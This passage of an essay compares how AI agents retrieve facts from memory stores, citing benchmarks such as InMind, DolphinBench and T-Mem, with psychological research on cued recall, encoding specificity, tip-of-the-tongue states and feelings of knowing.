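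A stronger model didn't help. GPT-5.5 averaged 4.0, the same as GPT-5, while the smallest model, GPT-5-nano, averaged 4.8. Discarding each new record whose similarity to an existing one was 0.70 or higher did help. With this check, the agents recalled all five requirements in 18 of 20 new runs. In one of the two failures, the agent never saved a requirement. In the other, the check didn't flag "Traveler is vegetarian" and "User is vegetarian" as duplicates, and the store again grew too large for a single search.

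Instructing the model to repeat every requirement at the end of each reply worked even better, with a perfect score in all 20 runs. Repetition keeps the facts in context, as a profile does, and needs no query. Its cost grows with the length of the conversation and presumably with the number of facts. By turn 25 of a longer test, the store with the duplicate check cost less than repetition for every model.

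### Records that the model ignores

*When Does Memory Help?* (2026) reports a pilot in which agents failed to act on the correct fact between 45 and 53 per cent of the time, even when it was in their context. The pilot used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, so these figures may be a poor guide to current agents.

In *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), 61 to 62 per cent of the errors made by three memory systems came after they had retrieved the relevant memory. The model may have ignored the memory in some of these cases and wrongly relied on it in others. The benchmark tests sycophancy, and some of its tasks set a user's stored belief against better evidence, so the model should set that belief aside.

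Garg and colleagues, by contrast, found few reasoning errors once the right records were in the context. The difference may arise because their questions are mostly about the stored fact itself, so its relevance is obvious, whereas an agent carrying out a task has to notice that a remembered fact applies. On InMind, GPT-5-mini still failed in 16 per cent of cases when the fact was right beside the question, which is a real weakness but a much smaller one than failing to retrieve the fact.

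### Attempted remedies

The simplest remedy is to keep important facts in the agent's context at all times. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a single text file of at most 200 lines, which another copy of the model rewrote after each session. This raised GPT-5-mini's score on indirect questions to 68.8 per cent without any search, compared with 84.0 per cent when it was given only the relevant fact.

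MemoryOS also puts a user profile in every context, but it scored only 14.4 per cent because the important fact rarely got into the profile. Li and colleagues describe this as a routing problem, in which the system must decide which facts should always be visible. MemoryOS promotes records partly by how much they are used, which is a poor way to find a fact that may matter only once. A 200-line file will also fill up eventually, and keeping personal details in every prompt exposes them more widely than retrieving them when necessary.

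*RippleMem* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the records it has already found as cues for finding others. It stores conversations as records of separate events and links records that have similar meanings or share people, places or times. An ordinary search finds the first few records. A language model then checks whether anything is missing, chooses which records to continue from, and describes the missing information. The system follows the links from those records and scores the linked records by how well they match this description. In the paper's example, a search finds a plan for a dinner, and the system then looks for the guest's dietary restrictions and the type of restaurant.

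RippleMem answered 87.1 per cent of the questions in LoCoMo correctly, compared with 83.1 per cent when the researchers turned off the step that follows links. On LongMemEval-S, another test of memory for long conversations, it scored 84.8 per cent under one set of conditions and 86.6 per cent under another, compared with 75.8 and 83.0 per cent for the best earlier systems. These are useful gains on questions whose evidence lies in several places, but Ji and colleagues report no results on InMind.

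Their method probably would not find the cat. The question about lilies would first return the records about fresh flowers and Saturday's dinner. Both involve the user, but so does almost every record in the store, so a shared person is a weak clue. To pick out the cat, the model would have to describe the missing information as, say, "pets in the house", which again means guessing the bridge. The guess could at least draw on some of the user's circumstances, and a mention of a scratched sofa in one of the first records might be enough to suggest a pet.

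Another approach is to do the guessing when storing the fact. *T-Mem* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write "triggers" for each memory, describing future situations where the memory might matter. A colleague's seafood allergy might get a trigger about choosing a restaurant for a team dinner. A later query can then match the trigger instead of the memory. For the cat, a good trigger would be "buying flowers or houseplants", which is much closer to a question about lilies than "owns a cat" is.

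With this approach, the model starts from the cat and tries to list everything that could harm it, rather than starting from lilies and trying to list everything in the user's life that could matter. There are many dangers to a cat too, but the model can list them without keeping a user waiting. The list will still have gaps, and a trigger about food that is poisonous to cats would not help with lilies.

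T-Mem scored 74.8 per cent on the linked remarks in LoCoMo-Plus, which also lack an obvious similarity to each other. The best earlier system scored 48.6. Without the triggers for whole scenes, T-Mem's score fell to 52.6, so those triggers account for most of the improvement. Some of the researchers also worked on LoCoMo-Plus. Language models wrote the benchmark's remarks, so models may anticipate the connections between them fairly easily. Guo and colleagues say they couldn't measure the benefit of triggers for single facts, the kind the cat record would need.

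MemDream, the system in *Remember Before You're Asked* (2026), tests its own memory before the user asks anything. In one example, it poses itself a question and finds that a severe nut allergy and a love of baking are in separate, unlinked records. It merges them into one record with a warning about nuts in recipes, and the search finds this record when the user later asks for a quick snack. Retrieval accuracy (F1) on the example's test question rose from 0.28 to 0.94, but a single example doesn't show how often the system finds the right facts to merge.

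### Whether newer models have narrowed the gap

The models tested in InMind were modest even when the benchmark appeared, and a stronger model that wrote its own queries would probably guess more bridges. There seem to be no later results on InMind, so the best evidence comes from other tests.

*DolphinBench* (Rathi, Yadav and Singh, 2026) tests agents on 600 practical tasks for three simulated professionals, each with several years of messages to an assistant. The tasks are instructions rather than questions about the past, so an agent has to "know to remember". In one, a startup's chief executive asks for a small latte without naming a café, and the agent has to order from the one she once said she preferred. The benchmark includes only tasks that GPT-5.6-Luna completed twice with the relevant messages in its context and failed twice without them.

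| Model | Lowest score, by memory system | Highest score, by memory system |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 59.2 | 70.7 |
| MiniMax M3 | 20.0 | 47.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 26.3 | 35.8 |

With its best memory system, GPT-5.6-Luna failed about 29 per cent of the tasks that it could do when given the right messages. On InMind, the corresponding gap between the control and the best retrieval system was 68 points. GPT-5.6-Luna scored 65.7 per cent with the agent program's built-in memory, so a specialised memory system added only five points.

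But this comparison may overstate the progress. Rathi and colleagues didn't remove tasks in which the request resembled the stored fact. The chief executive had said that she went to the café "if i'm out early enough", and her later request begins with "I'm out early", so a similarity search could easily match the two. They also selected the tasks with GPT-5.6-Luna, which favours that model over the other two, and they work for Mem0, whose product came first with two of the three models. The scores don't show how many failures came from not searching and how many from searching badly.

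The gap has probably narrowed for everyday preferences, at least with some models, and T-Mem's results suggest it also narrows when a system prepares for future questions. There is still no good evidence that agents have become much better at thinking of the right query for facts like the one about the cat, which matter only because of knowledge that neither the record nor the request contains.

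## Cued and uncued recall in people and in agents

People also fail to recall things they have stored, and a good hint often helps. In *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, Tulving and Pearlstone (1966) measured how much a hint can recover. Their results come from 929 Toronto-area high-school students who listened to recorded lists of 12, 24 or 48 words. Each list contained one, two or four words from each of several categories, and the recording named each category before its words, as in "weapons: bomb, cannon". The students had to remember the words but not the category names.

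Half of each class then received a booklet of blank numbered lines, and the other half received one that also gave the category names. With 48 words from 48 categories, students who had the names recalled about 35 words, while those without them recalled fewer than 16. The gap was smaller for shorter lists and for lists with more words per category. With 24 words in groups of four, students recalled 15.1 words with the names and 13.4 without them. With 12 words in groups of four, the gap was too small to be reliable.

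Both groups had heard the same recording, and none of the students knew beforehand which booklet they would get. The two groups should therefore have had much the same words in memory when the test began. If the missing words had been gone from memory, the cue "weapons" couldn't have restored them. Tulving and Pearlstone also gave the category names to the students who had started without them, and these students then recalled more words from every list except the list of 12 words in groups of four.

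Guessing explains only a small part of the gain from category names, even though some words, such as "bomb" for a weapon, are easy to guess. Tulving and Pearlstone estimated its effect using norms for the words that people think of when they hear a category name. For the 24 words in groups of four, students given the category names wrote down 3.1 more words than the others. Guessing would have made about 0.16 of those correct, but the actual gain was 1.7 correct words.

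Tulving and Pearlstone called words "available" if they were in memory and "accessible" if the student could produce them under the conditions of the test. A word that a student had stored but couldn't recall would be available in their sense but not in Block's, which requires readiness for use. For Tulving and Pearlstone, as for Elga and Rayo, accessibility depends on the conditions, since a student could recall a word with one booklet but not with the other.

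They warned against treating what a person can recall as all that is in memory, since people might have recalled more than 35 words with better cues. Noba's *Memory (Encoding, Storage, Retrieval)*, an introductory text, explains that no current method can show whether forgotten childhood events still exist in some latent form. With an agent, anyone can check what is stored by inspecting the memory store directly.

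### Cues that were present at the time

A category name is a very helpful hint, because the experimenters knew the words and had already paired each one with its category in the recording. It is more like the query "what animals live in the user's home?" than the question about lilies. Would a related hint have worked if the students had not encountered it during learning?

Tulving and Osler argued in 1968 that a cue works only if the person stored its relation to the word along with the word itself. The rival view was that a strong association from ordinary life is enough, so that "white" should always help people recall "black". Thomson and Tulving (1970) tested the two views against each other in *Associative Encoding and Retrieval*. They showed 180 students lists of 24 words. Some students saw each word alone, some with a weak associate (train–BLACK), and some with a strong one (white–BLACK).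 In a word-association test, people given the strong associates had replied with the target word 42 per cent of the time on average, compared with 1 per cent for the weak ones.

The table gives the average number of words recalled.

| Cue during study | No cue at test | Weak cue at test | Strong cue at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1 | 11.1 | 19.0 |
| Weak | 10.7 | 15.7 | 13.9 |
| Strong | 12.2 | 9.2 | 20.2 |

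Weak cues helped only the students who had studied with them. Students who first saw a weak cue at the test did worse than those given no cue. An agent can have similar trouble when a poor query fills its context window with irrelevant records.

The crucial result is that students who studied with weak cues and then received strong ones recalled 13.9 words. If a cue absent at study were useless at test, they should have recalled about 10.7, and if ordinary associations were enough, about 19. Thomson and Tulving suspected that some students had ignored the weak cues and studied the words in their own way. In a second experiment, they first gave students two lists with the same weak cues at study and at test, to teach them to rely on those cues. The students recalled about 18 words from each list. When the test for a later list unexpectedly used strong cues, they recalled about 5.5, no better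 than with no cues. In a third experiment, the researchers told students which cues were new, which ruled out simple confusion. The students recalled 73 per cent of the words with the original weak cue and 33 per cent with a new strong one.

This is the evidence for what Tulving called encoding specificity. A person who studied "train–BLACK" has stored a particular event, and "white" was not part of it. But the explanation of the first experiment is hard to check, because whenever a cue that was absent during study works, one can say that the person must have thought of it while studying. Thomson and Tulving also acknowledge that another psychologist, Harry Bahrick, had found that absent cues helped considerably. It seems safer to treat encoding specificity as a strong tendency than as a law.

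The encoding specificity principle is easier to apply to agents than to people, because we can see what agents encoded. *Encoding specificity revisited* (2012) quotes Tulving and Thomson's 1973 statement that "what is stored determines what retrieval cues are effective". This is literally true of a store that compares embeddings, because the program computes each record's embedding from the text it saved. If it saved "the cat has scratched the new sofa again", a later question about sofas might return the record. If it shortened this to "the user owns a cat", the sofa would no longer work as a cue. T-Mem writes triggers for each memory, which add cues that were absent from the original conversation.

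### Recalling what one failed to recognize

Tulving (1968), in *When is recall higher than recognition?*, showed that people sometimes remember a word better when cued with a different word than when shown the word itself. He had 16 students learn 48 pairs such as TOOTH–ACHE and AIR–PORT until they could give the second word of every pair twice in a row without a mistake. He then gave them a list of 96 words and as much time as they wanted to mark the 48 second words. On average they missed 4.6 of them, although they had just produced every one. They wrongly marked fewer than one new word each, so they weren't choosing at random.

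Tulving and Thomson obtained a much larger effect in 1973. As *Encoding specificity revisited* describes it, their experiment had four stages:

1. People studied words with weak cues, such as whisky–WATER.
2. They saw strong associates of the same words, such as "lake", and wrote down six words that each brought to mind. "Water" was often among them.
3. They circled any of their own words that they recognized from the first stage.
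4. They saw the original cues, such as "whisky", and tried to recall the words that went with them.

In the third stage, people recognized only 24 per cent of the words they had written down, but in the last stage they recalled 63 per cent of the words. They could therefore recall words they had failed to recognize a few minutes earlier. Apparently, thinking of "water" as something to swim in didn't match their memory of "water" as something to put in whisky.

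The effect varied greatly between words. People recognized "queen" and "cut" more than half the time, but never "water", "cold" or "light". *Encoding specificity revisited* tested whether recognition depends on the two cues bringing out the same aspect of a word's meaning. In its first experiment, people recognized 46 and 53 per cent of the words when both cues had the same kind of relation to the word, either similar or opposite in meaning. They recognized 32 and 46 per cent when the relations differed, so the results only partly support this explanation.

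Tulving and Thomson argued against the theory that people recall by thinking of candidates and then recognizing the right one. Their subjects thought of "water" and then rejected it. But the theory fairly describes how an agent would have to guess the connection between lilies and cats and then check its store. The checking should be much easier for an agent than for those subjects, because a query about cats will match "the user owns a cat" whatever the user was talking about when they mentioned the cat.

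Some of what people produce in response to a cue may not be a memory. In *Recallable but not recognizable* (Ozubko, Sirianni and colleagues, 2021), students studied 24 words and then tried to produce them, either without cues or with strong associates that they had not seen during study. After typing each word, they said whether it had been on the list. They judged 22 per cent of the studied words they produced with cues to be new, compared with 7 per cent without cues. The number of words they both produced and recognized was about the same with and without cues, so the cues mainly added words that the students didn't know they had studied.

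Ozubko and colleagues suggest that a cue's meaning makes a related word easier to produce, even without any memory of studying it. This may explain some of the extra words that students given cues produced in Tulving and Pearlstone's experiment. The problem is probably smaller there because the students had heard the category names during learning. An agent can also give the right answer without retrieving anything, as some did in InMind, but researchers can check an agent's search results.

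### How people recall without a given cue

Tulving and Pearlstone's students with blank booklets also used cues, but they had to supply their own. When they recalled a word from a category with several words, the next word they wrote was nearly always from the same category (89 to 97 per cent of the time, depending on the list). They recalled an average of 2.32 words from each category that they recalled at all, the same average as students who had the category names. The students without the names had therefore mostly missed whole categories, rather than words within the categories they remembered.

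Unsworth, Spillers and Brewer (2012), in *Working memory capacity and retrieval limitations from long-term memory*, explain this as a two-step search. A person starts with a very general cue, such as "the list I have just seen", and uses it to find a category. The category then serves as the cue for the words in it. If this is right, people should pause between categories. Unsworth and colleagues gave 60 students lists of 24 words in four categories and timed their typing. The gap between consecutive words averaged 3.3 seconds within a category and 7.0 seconds between categories. Within a category, people recalled words about as fast as when the experimenters had supplied the category's name.

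Half of the students had scored high on tests of working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while doing something else, and half had scored low. Without cues, the low scorers found an average of 3.0 of the four categories, and the high scorers found 3.7. Giving students the category names raised recall by ten percentage points for the low scorers and four for the high scorers.

Category names alone did not always close the gap. In a second experiment, the two groups did equally well when a category contained three words, but the high scorers did better when it contained nine. Psychologists call this cue overload, meaning that the more memories a cue matches, the less it helps with recalling any one of them. In an example Noba gives from research on famous authors, people who fail to recognize "Shaw" as an author's name can often supply it when they see "George Bernard", but "William"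 may not bring "Shakespeare" to mind because it fits too many people.

Like a student with a blank booklet, an agent with a search tool has to produce the cue itself. It can also use records it has already found to find more, as RippleMem does by following links between them. The fixed set of searches suggested earlier might help for the same reason that having category names in the booklet helped students. Cue overload would limit the benefit, though, because a search for "family" could match far more records than the retriever returns.

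The students had two advantages over an agent asked about lilies. Like Jack with his neighbour's name, they knew they were trying to remember something and roughly what it was. They could also start with almost no cue, whereas a similarity search needs a query.

### Memories that nobody looked for

People also remember things when they aren't trying to. Noba gives the example of a song on the radio that brings back a party from years ago. Psychologists call such memories involuntary. The philosophical essay *Are there Special Mechanisms of Involuntary Memory?* describes a book by the psychologist Dorthe Berntsen as the most sustained attempt to explain how they differ from deliberate ones. Roughly, Berntsen thinks both come from the same memory system and differ mainly in how retrieval starts. The essay defends a version of this view but leaves it to experiments to decide whether it is true.

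Involuntary memories are common enough to study in a laboratory. In the first study of *Do intuitive ideas of the qualities that should characterize involuntary and voluntary memories affect their classification?*, 48 people reported any memory that came to mind during a vigilance task, which requires steady attention. They reported an average of about ten memories each, compared with about 14 when the researchers asked them to recall memories deliberately.

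The exact numbers of involuntary memories people report don't mean much, because they depend on how the study is run. *Modifying the Frequency and Characteristics of Involuntary Autobiographical Memories* (Vannucci, Batool and colleagues, 2014) found that people reported more memories when they knew the purpose of the study, and when the researchers interrupted them at fixed times to ask what they were thinking. Some of the memories people report under these conditions may not be entirely involuntary.

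Diaries avoid some of the artificiality of laboratory recall. In *Imagery retrieval may explain why recall of negative scenes contains more accurate detail*, 29 people kept a diary for a week after viewing scenes in a laboratory. They recalled scenes involuntarily nearly seven times on average. In 85 per cent of these cases, the person had already recalled the scene in the laboratory. Recalling a scene may make later recall more likely, much as the Smallville rule gives a higher score to a memory that the program has just retrieved. But some scenes may be memorable enough to be recalled both times.

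Remembering to do something later, which psychologists call prospective memory, is a more practical case. Someone who means to give a colleague a message has to think of it when they meet, without anyone asking for it. In 1990, the psychologists Gilles Einstein and Mark McDaniel introduced a laboratory version. People work on a separate memory task and are also told to press a key if a particular word, such as "rake", appears. According to McDaniel and Einstein, they can either keep watching for the word, which takes effort, or get on with the task and rely on the word to bring the intention to mind.

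Each kind of remembering has a rough counterpart in an agent.

| In people | What supplies the cue | Nearest arrangement in an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Recall with category names | The experimenter | An automatic search that uses the user's message |
| Recall without category names | The person, from the context and from words already recalled | A search tool for which the model writes the query |
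| Involuntary memory | Something the person happens to notice or think about | An automatic search that returns a record nobody asked for |
| Remembering an intention by watching for the moment | The person's own watchfulness | An instruction that stays in the context window |
| Remembering an intention when the event brings it to mind | The event | An automatic search in which the message resembles the stored intention |

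The comparison in the first row makes the agent look better than it should, because an experimenter chooses a category name to match the words being recalled, while a user's message may not match anything in the store.

In the third row, automatic search can return memories nobody was looking for. A question about sofas could return a remark about a cat that scratched one. However, the record still has to resemble the message. The importance and recency terms of the Smallville rule are an exception, but they favour serious or recent memories whether or not they matter now.

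People have far more chances to be reminded than agents do. A smell, a face or a passing thought can bring back a memory at any moment, while an agent's program searches only at set points, usually with the latest message. This difference might be fairly easy to reduce. The program could also run a search on each paragraph of the model's reasoning. If the model wrote that lilies are poisonous to cats, the search would probably return the record about the user's cat. The reasoning would have to mention the danger, but not the possibility that this user had a cat, and the model would not have to request a search. That would be quite close to an involuntary memory, though it would require extra searches and bring in many irrelevant records.

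It isn't clear that a person would do better with the lilies. None of these experiments tested whether people remember a friend's cat when the conversation turns to flowers. A strict reading of encoding specificity suggests that they often wouldn't, since lilies weren't part of the occasion when they learned about the cat.

### Keys, queries and values

Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, offer a more exact comparison between human memory and machines. In a key-value memory, each item has two parts. The value is the content, and the key is a separate representation used only to find it. Gershman and colleagues compare keys to the index of a book, which is good for finding subjects but doesn't explain them. A query retrieves

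$$\hat{v} = \sum_n \alpha_n v_n, \qquad \alpha = \sigma(S(K, q))$$

Here $v_n$ is the value of item $n$, $K$ contains all the keys, and $S$ measures how well each key matches the query $q$. The function $\sigma$ turns these scores into weights $\alpha_n$ that usually favour the best matches.

Gershman and colleagues focus mainly on the brain and on neural networks such as transformers, but an agent's memory store fits the same scheme. The key is a record's embedding, the value is its text, and $S$ is cosine similarity. The function $\sigma$ gives a weight of 1 to the top $k$ records and 0 to the others. The program then lists the chosen texts instead of adding them together.

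Gershman and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus holds the keys and the neocortex holds the values. They also think that the main limit on memory is retrieval, not storage. In one experiment they cite, people learned where words belonged on a display. Over time they recalled fewer locations, but the ones they did recall were as precise as before. In another, people saw a series of word lists and had to recall the second-to-last one. Their success depended on the length of that list, not on the length of the list after it. This suggests that the later words hadn't pushed the earlier ones out.

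These results are good evidence that much forgetting is a failure of retrieval. Gershman and colleagues go further and propose that the brain never erases memories. That is harder to establish, because the return of some forgotten memories doesn't show that all of them are still there. Tulving and Pearlstone left open the possibility that some words decay. Gershman and colleagues describe the links between brains and machines as speculative.

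The scheme also makes the earlier contrast between a model's attention and an ordinary search more exact. A transformer computes keys and queries from its inputs with two different learned matrices, $W_k$ and $W_q$. If $x$ represents the current input and $x_n$ a stored one, both as row vectors, the match between them is, apart from a scaling factor,

$$q \cdot k_n = (x W_q)(x_n W_k)^{\top} = x\, W_q W_k^{\top} x_n^{\top}$$

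Training can give $W_q W_k^{\top}$ almost any form, so "lilies" could match "cat" strongly without resembling it. If the matrix were the identity, the attention score would be an ordinary measure of resemblance between the two inputs. A retriever that uses one network for both queries and records mostly measures resemblance. Some retrievers use separate networks and could in principle learn to match dissimilar texts, though Wikum and colleagues' results suggest that this is difficult.

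The two kinds of memory also differ in their keys. In an ordinary store, the program computes the key from the text of the value, so two records that say nearly the same thing have nearly the same key. This is why duplicate notes about a vegetarian traveller could push other requirements off the list. According to Gershman and colleagues, the brain's keys serve to tell memories apart. When people learn routes that overlap, the hippocampus's representations of the shared stretches gradually become less alike than its representations of other places.

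An agent retrieves its record word for word, whereas people rebuild an event from traces and from what they now believe, so they can remember details that never happened. According to Noba, recalling something also makes it easier to recall again and can make related memories harder to recall. Searching an agent's store normally changes nothing, unless the scoring rule takes account of past retrievals.

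## Tip-of-the-tongue states and their counterparts in language models

People in a tip-of-the-tongue state are sure that they know a word or a name and feel that it is about to come to them, but they can't produce it. They are aware that a particular word is missing, whereas a student who left a word off one of Tulving and Pearlstone's lists may not have noticed. *A Review of the Tip-of-the-Tongue Experience* (Brown, 1991) reports that this state occurs about once a week, more often as people get older, and often with proper names. About half the time, people find the word before the experience ends.

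Cleary and Schwartz (2025), in *Introduction and History of Research on Tip-of-the-Tongue States*, define the tip-of-the-tongue state partly by the feeling that accompanies it. Under this definition, a person who can't recall a word and has no such feeling is not in a tip-of-the-tongue state.

### Searching for "sextant"

*The "Tip of the Tongue" Phenomenon* (Brown and McNeill, 1966) reports the first experiment on tip-of-the-tongue states. Brown and McNeill read 56 students the definitions of 49 rare words, such as "sampan", "nepotism" and "ambergris". Students who knew the word at once, or had no idea, waited. Those who felt sure they knew it and were about to recall it filled in a form. They guessed its first letter and number of syllables, and wrote down any other words that came to mind, separating those that sounded like the missing word from those with a similar meaning. Brown and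 McNeill then read out the word, and the students marked whether it was the one they had been looking for.

The students reported 360 of these states. In 233 of them, Brown and McNeill could tell which word the student had been looking for, because the student either recalled it or recognized it when they heard it. In these cases, the students guessed the first letter correctly 57 per cent of the time and the number of syllables equally often. Of the words they listed as similar in sound, 49 per cent began with the right letter, compared with 8 per cent of those they listed as similar in meaning.

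The definition of "sextant", an instrument that sailors use to measure angles, put nine students into a tip-of-the-tongue state. Some thought of "astrolabe", "compass" and "protractor", and some of "secant", "sextet" and "sexton". Brown and McNeill suggest two searches. The first uses the meaning of the definition and finds other instruments, along with an incomplete entry for the target, which might contain only its first and last letters and its number of syllables. The second uses those fragments to find words that sound similar. The student can reject "sextet" because it doesn't fit the definition, but its middle letters may help the student recall the missing ones in "sextant". In this speculative model, the search uses its own results as new cues, as RippleMem does with an agent's records.

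Students also had more accurate information about a word when they were closer to recalling it. They guessed the first letter correctly in 42 per cent of the cases where they only recognized the word after Brown and McNeill read it out, and in 56 per cent of the cases where they recalled it before then.

However, Brown and McNeill didn't ask for first letters when students failed to recall a word but didn't feel it was on the tip of the tongue, so they couldn't show that people know more about a word when they have that feeling. Cleary and Schwartz describe a 2023 study by Huebert and colleagues that made the comparison. People offered more guesses about a word when they had the feeling, but the guesses were no more likely to be right. The feeling may therefore be part of the reason people report fragments, since people who are sure they know a word may try harder to guess.

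The best-known explanation of why the word fails to come is the transmission deficit hypothesis, which Burke and colleagues proposed in 1991. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) summarizes it as saying that the person has the word's meaning, but the connection from the meaning to the sound is too weak. If so, a cue about sound should help more than one about meaning, which the person already has. In *The tip-of-the-tongue phenomenon*, Meyer and Bock (1992) gave people definitions of rare words followed by cue words and found, as predicted, that cues that sounded like the target helped most. This result also counts against the idea that similar-sounding words cause the tip-of-the-tongue state by blocking the target.

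### Where the feeling comes from

In 1965, a year before Brown and McNeill's paper, the psychologist Joseph Hart published a way of testing whether such feelings are accurate. He asked people questions, and when they couldn't answer one, he asked whether they would recognize the answer if they saw it. Then he gave them a multiple-choice test. Their judgments, which psychologists call feelings of knowing, predicted how well they did on the test. Feelings of knowing are broader than tip-of-the-tongue states, because a person can expect to recognize an answer without feeling close to recalling it.

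Hart thought that people have an internal monitor that detects whether an item is in memory, even when they can't retrieve it. Such a monitor would stop people from searching for things they had never learned and from giving up on things they had learned. *How Do We Know That We Know?* (Koriat, 1993) compares the monitor to a computer's directory, which shows whether a file is on the disk without anyone having to open it.

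Koriat doesn't believe that people have a directory. In his view, they find out whether they know something by trying to retrieve it. The attempt brings up fragments of the word, related facts and memories of where they learned it, and people judge from how much comes to mind and how easily. They can't directly tell which of these fragments are correct. If $c$ is the amount of correct partial information and $w$ the amount of wrong partial information, the feeling depends on the total:

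$$\text{feeling of knowing} = f(c + w), \qquad f \text{ increasing}$$

The chance of recognizing the right answer, by contrast, should rise with $c$ but not with $w$. The feeling is still usually accurate because most of what people recall is correct, so a large total normally means a large $c$.

Testing this requires questions that bring wrong answers to mind, such as the capital of Australia, which many people think is Sydney. In *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, Koriat (1995) gave 36 students 95 general-knowledge questions, including many deceptive ones. The students answered if they could, estimated their chances of picking the right answer out of four, and later took the multiple-choice test. Their feeling of knowing was stronger for questions to which more people came up with an answer, right or wrong. It predicted success on questions that mostly produced correct answers.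 On the deceptive questions, it either did not predict success or was stronger when students were more likely to be wrong.

This is hard to explain if people have a monitor that detects the answer itself. Another theory that doesn't require a monitor attributes the feeling to familiarity with the question. In experiments supporting this theory, seeing words from the question beforehand made the feeling stronger, but seeing the answer beforehand did not. The two theories could both be partly right. In Koriat's view, the feeling tracks what Tulving and Pearlstone called accessibility, not what is stored.

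### No cue, or no signal

Brown and McNeill quote William James, who wrote in the 1890s that the missing name leaves "a gap that is intensely active". A person trying to recall the name can tell when a suggested one is wrong. An agent asked about lilies has no such gap. Its store contains the record about the cat, but nothing indicates to the agent that the record exists.

| Situation | Is there a signal that something is there to find? | Is there a cue that works? |
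|---|---|---|
| The user asks the agent whether they have any pets. | Yes | Yes, the question itself |
| A student tries to recall the word "sextant". | Yes | Not yet |
| The user asks the agent about lilies. | No | No, though one would be easy to write |

The student has a definition, a feeling of knowing the word and perhaps its first letter, but no cue that retrieves it. The agent has almost the reverse problem, because it could easily write a query about pets but nothing prompts it to. A person in a tip-of-the-tongue state also has a reason to keep trying, whereas an agent that retrieves a record about fresh flowers has no reason to search again.

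Koriat's theory helps explain why a signal would be missing. If the feeling comes from trying to retrieve a memory, it can't occur when nobody has tried. Someone who bought lilies for a friend and forgot that she had a cat would presumably feel nothing either.

One could build Koriat's theory into an agent by treating search scores as a feeling of knowing. High scores would suggest that the store contained something useful. This might work when the user asks for a fact directly. In the invented example with the lilies, though, the records about flowers and the dinner scored highest. The agent would get a strong feeling of knowing from records unrelated to the danger, much like a person who thinks of Sydney.

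### Giving an agent a directory

Koriat uses a directory as a metaphor, but an agent that stores its memories as files can have an actual one. If the file names in its context window include "pets", the model has evidence that the store contains something about pets before it retrieves any of that content. This is close to the monitor Hart imagined, since the signal doesn't depend on a successful search.

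Unlike Hart's monitor, however, a file name is also the retrieval cue. The model can request the file called "pets" and read it, so it would rarely fail to retrieve the contents. A list of topics without file names would be closer to the human state. For example, the context window might contain the line "the user has talked about animals at home", while the details are in a database of several thousand records. The model would have evidence that relevant records exist but would still need a query that finds them. If the first search returned nothing useful, that evidence would be a reason to try again in different words.

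In Khan and Lipizzi's experiment, even knowing only that the traveller had given five requirements would have let an agent notice when its search returned four. The program would have had to count different requirements rather than records, because some records were duplicates.

A list of topics shows only that something is stored, not that it matters now, so the model would still have to connect "pets" with lilies. That should be much easier than thinking of pets unprompted, because both words would be in its context window. A list is also much shorter than a profile. A hundred topics of two or three words each might take 500 tokens.

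The weakness of a topic list is its names, because the writer of the list, like the writer of a profile, doesn't know what the questions will be. A remark about the cat might end up under "sofa repairs" because the cat had scratched the sofa, or under "miscellaneous". There seem to be no experiments on how much a topic list helps with tasks like those in InMind, although this would be simple to test.

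### Searching from a partly false description

People who can't recall a name often ask others, and on some websites they describe a half-remembered film, book or song and strangers try to identify it. TREC, a long-running series of tests for search systems, has made this into a task. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Tip-of-the-Tongue Track* (Arguello, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest results. The systems received 622 descriptions and had to find the right article for each among 6.4 million from Wikipedia.

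One searcher describes a clip from a black-and-white film, an "unknown charlie chaplin sort of movie", in which two people in a horse costume escape on a bicycle. The film is *Another Fine Mess*, which stars Laurel and Hardy, so the most distinctive name in the query is that of the wrong actor. Another searcher wants to name a man who appears in advertisements, perhaps for casinos, and on a talk show with several women, but is fairly sure it isn't the one with Whoopi Goldberg. A system that matches words would favour pages about Goldberg, even though the searcher mentioned her to rule her show out. Other descriptions include false details, or memories of where the searcher was at the time, which no article would mention.

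Of the 622 descriptions, 172 came from a website about films, and language models wrote 300 by imitating people with hazy memories. Staff in a tip-of-the-tongue state wrote the other 150. A program showed them pictures of celebrities, landmarks and films until they recognized a subject they couldn't name. They described it, then checked its Wikipedia page to confirm that it was the one they had meant.

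The main measure, NDCG, depends on how high the right article appears. With one right answer per query, the score for a query is

$$\frac{1}{\log_2(1 + \text{rank})}$$

The score is 1 if the article ranks first, 0.63 if it ranks second, about 0.29 if it ranks tenth, and 0 if it isn't among the system's first thousand results.

| System | Average NDCG | Right article in the first 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
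| Best submission | 0.68 | 91% |
| Best keyword baseline (BM25) | 0.17 | 49% |
| Embedding baseline | 0.05 | 27% |

Simple methods did badly, but the best system found the right article in nine out of ten cases and often ranked it near the top. Its score may be somewhat inflated, because few groups could be certain that their language models had not seen the test descriptions in training. The four best submissions all came from the same group.

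An agent could receive similar queries about its own memory. A user might ask for "that restaurant with the green door my sister recommended", when the door was blue and a brother recommended it. The agent's memory store would usually be thousands of times smaller than Wikipedia, which should make the search easier. The results suggest that a retriever can find the right item despite many errors if the description is long enough to include some correct details, but someone has to know that the item exists in order to describe it.

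### Facts in the model's weights

Language models can also fail to recall facts they learned in training. These facts are in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so recalling them doesn't involve searching a memory store or copying a record into the context window. Studies of this kind of recall are therefore not direct evidence about an agent's memory store, although they raise the same problem of separating what is stored from what a given question brings out.

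Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They had each model answer every question eight times, and calculated the share of gradable answers that were correct, $g(q)$. Their two main definitions, for a fact $f$, are:

$$\text{encoded: } \exists q \in E_f,\; g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{known: } \forall q \in Q_f,\; g(q) > 0.5$$

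$E_f$ contains two prompts that resemble the text where the fact probably first appeared in the model's training data. One is the opening of the Wikipedia passage, cut off just before the answer, and the other is the same passage ending in a question. A model encodes a fact if it succeeds on either prompt. $Q_f$ contains four ordinary questions without the passage. Two follow the order in which the article states the fact, and two reverse it. For example, "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" can be reversed to "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?" A model knows a fact only if it succeeds on all four questions.

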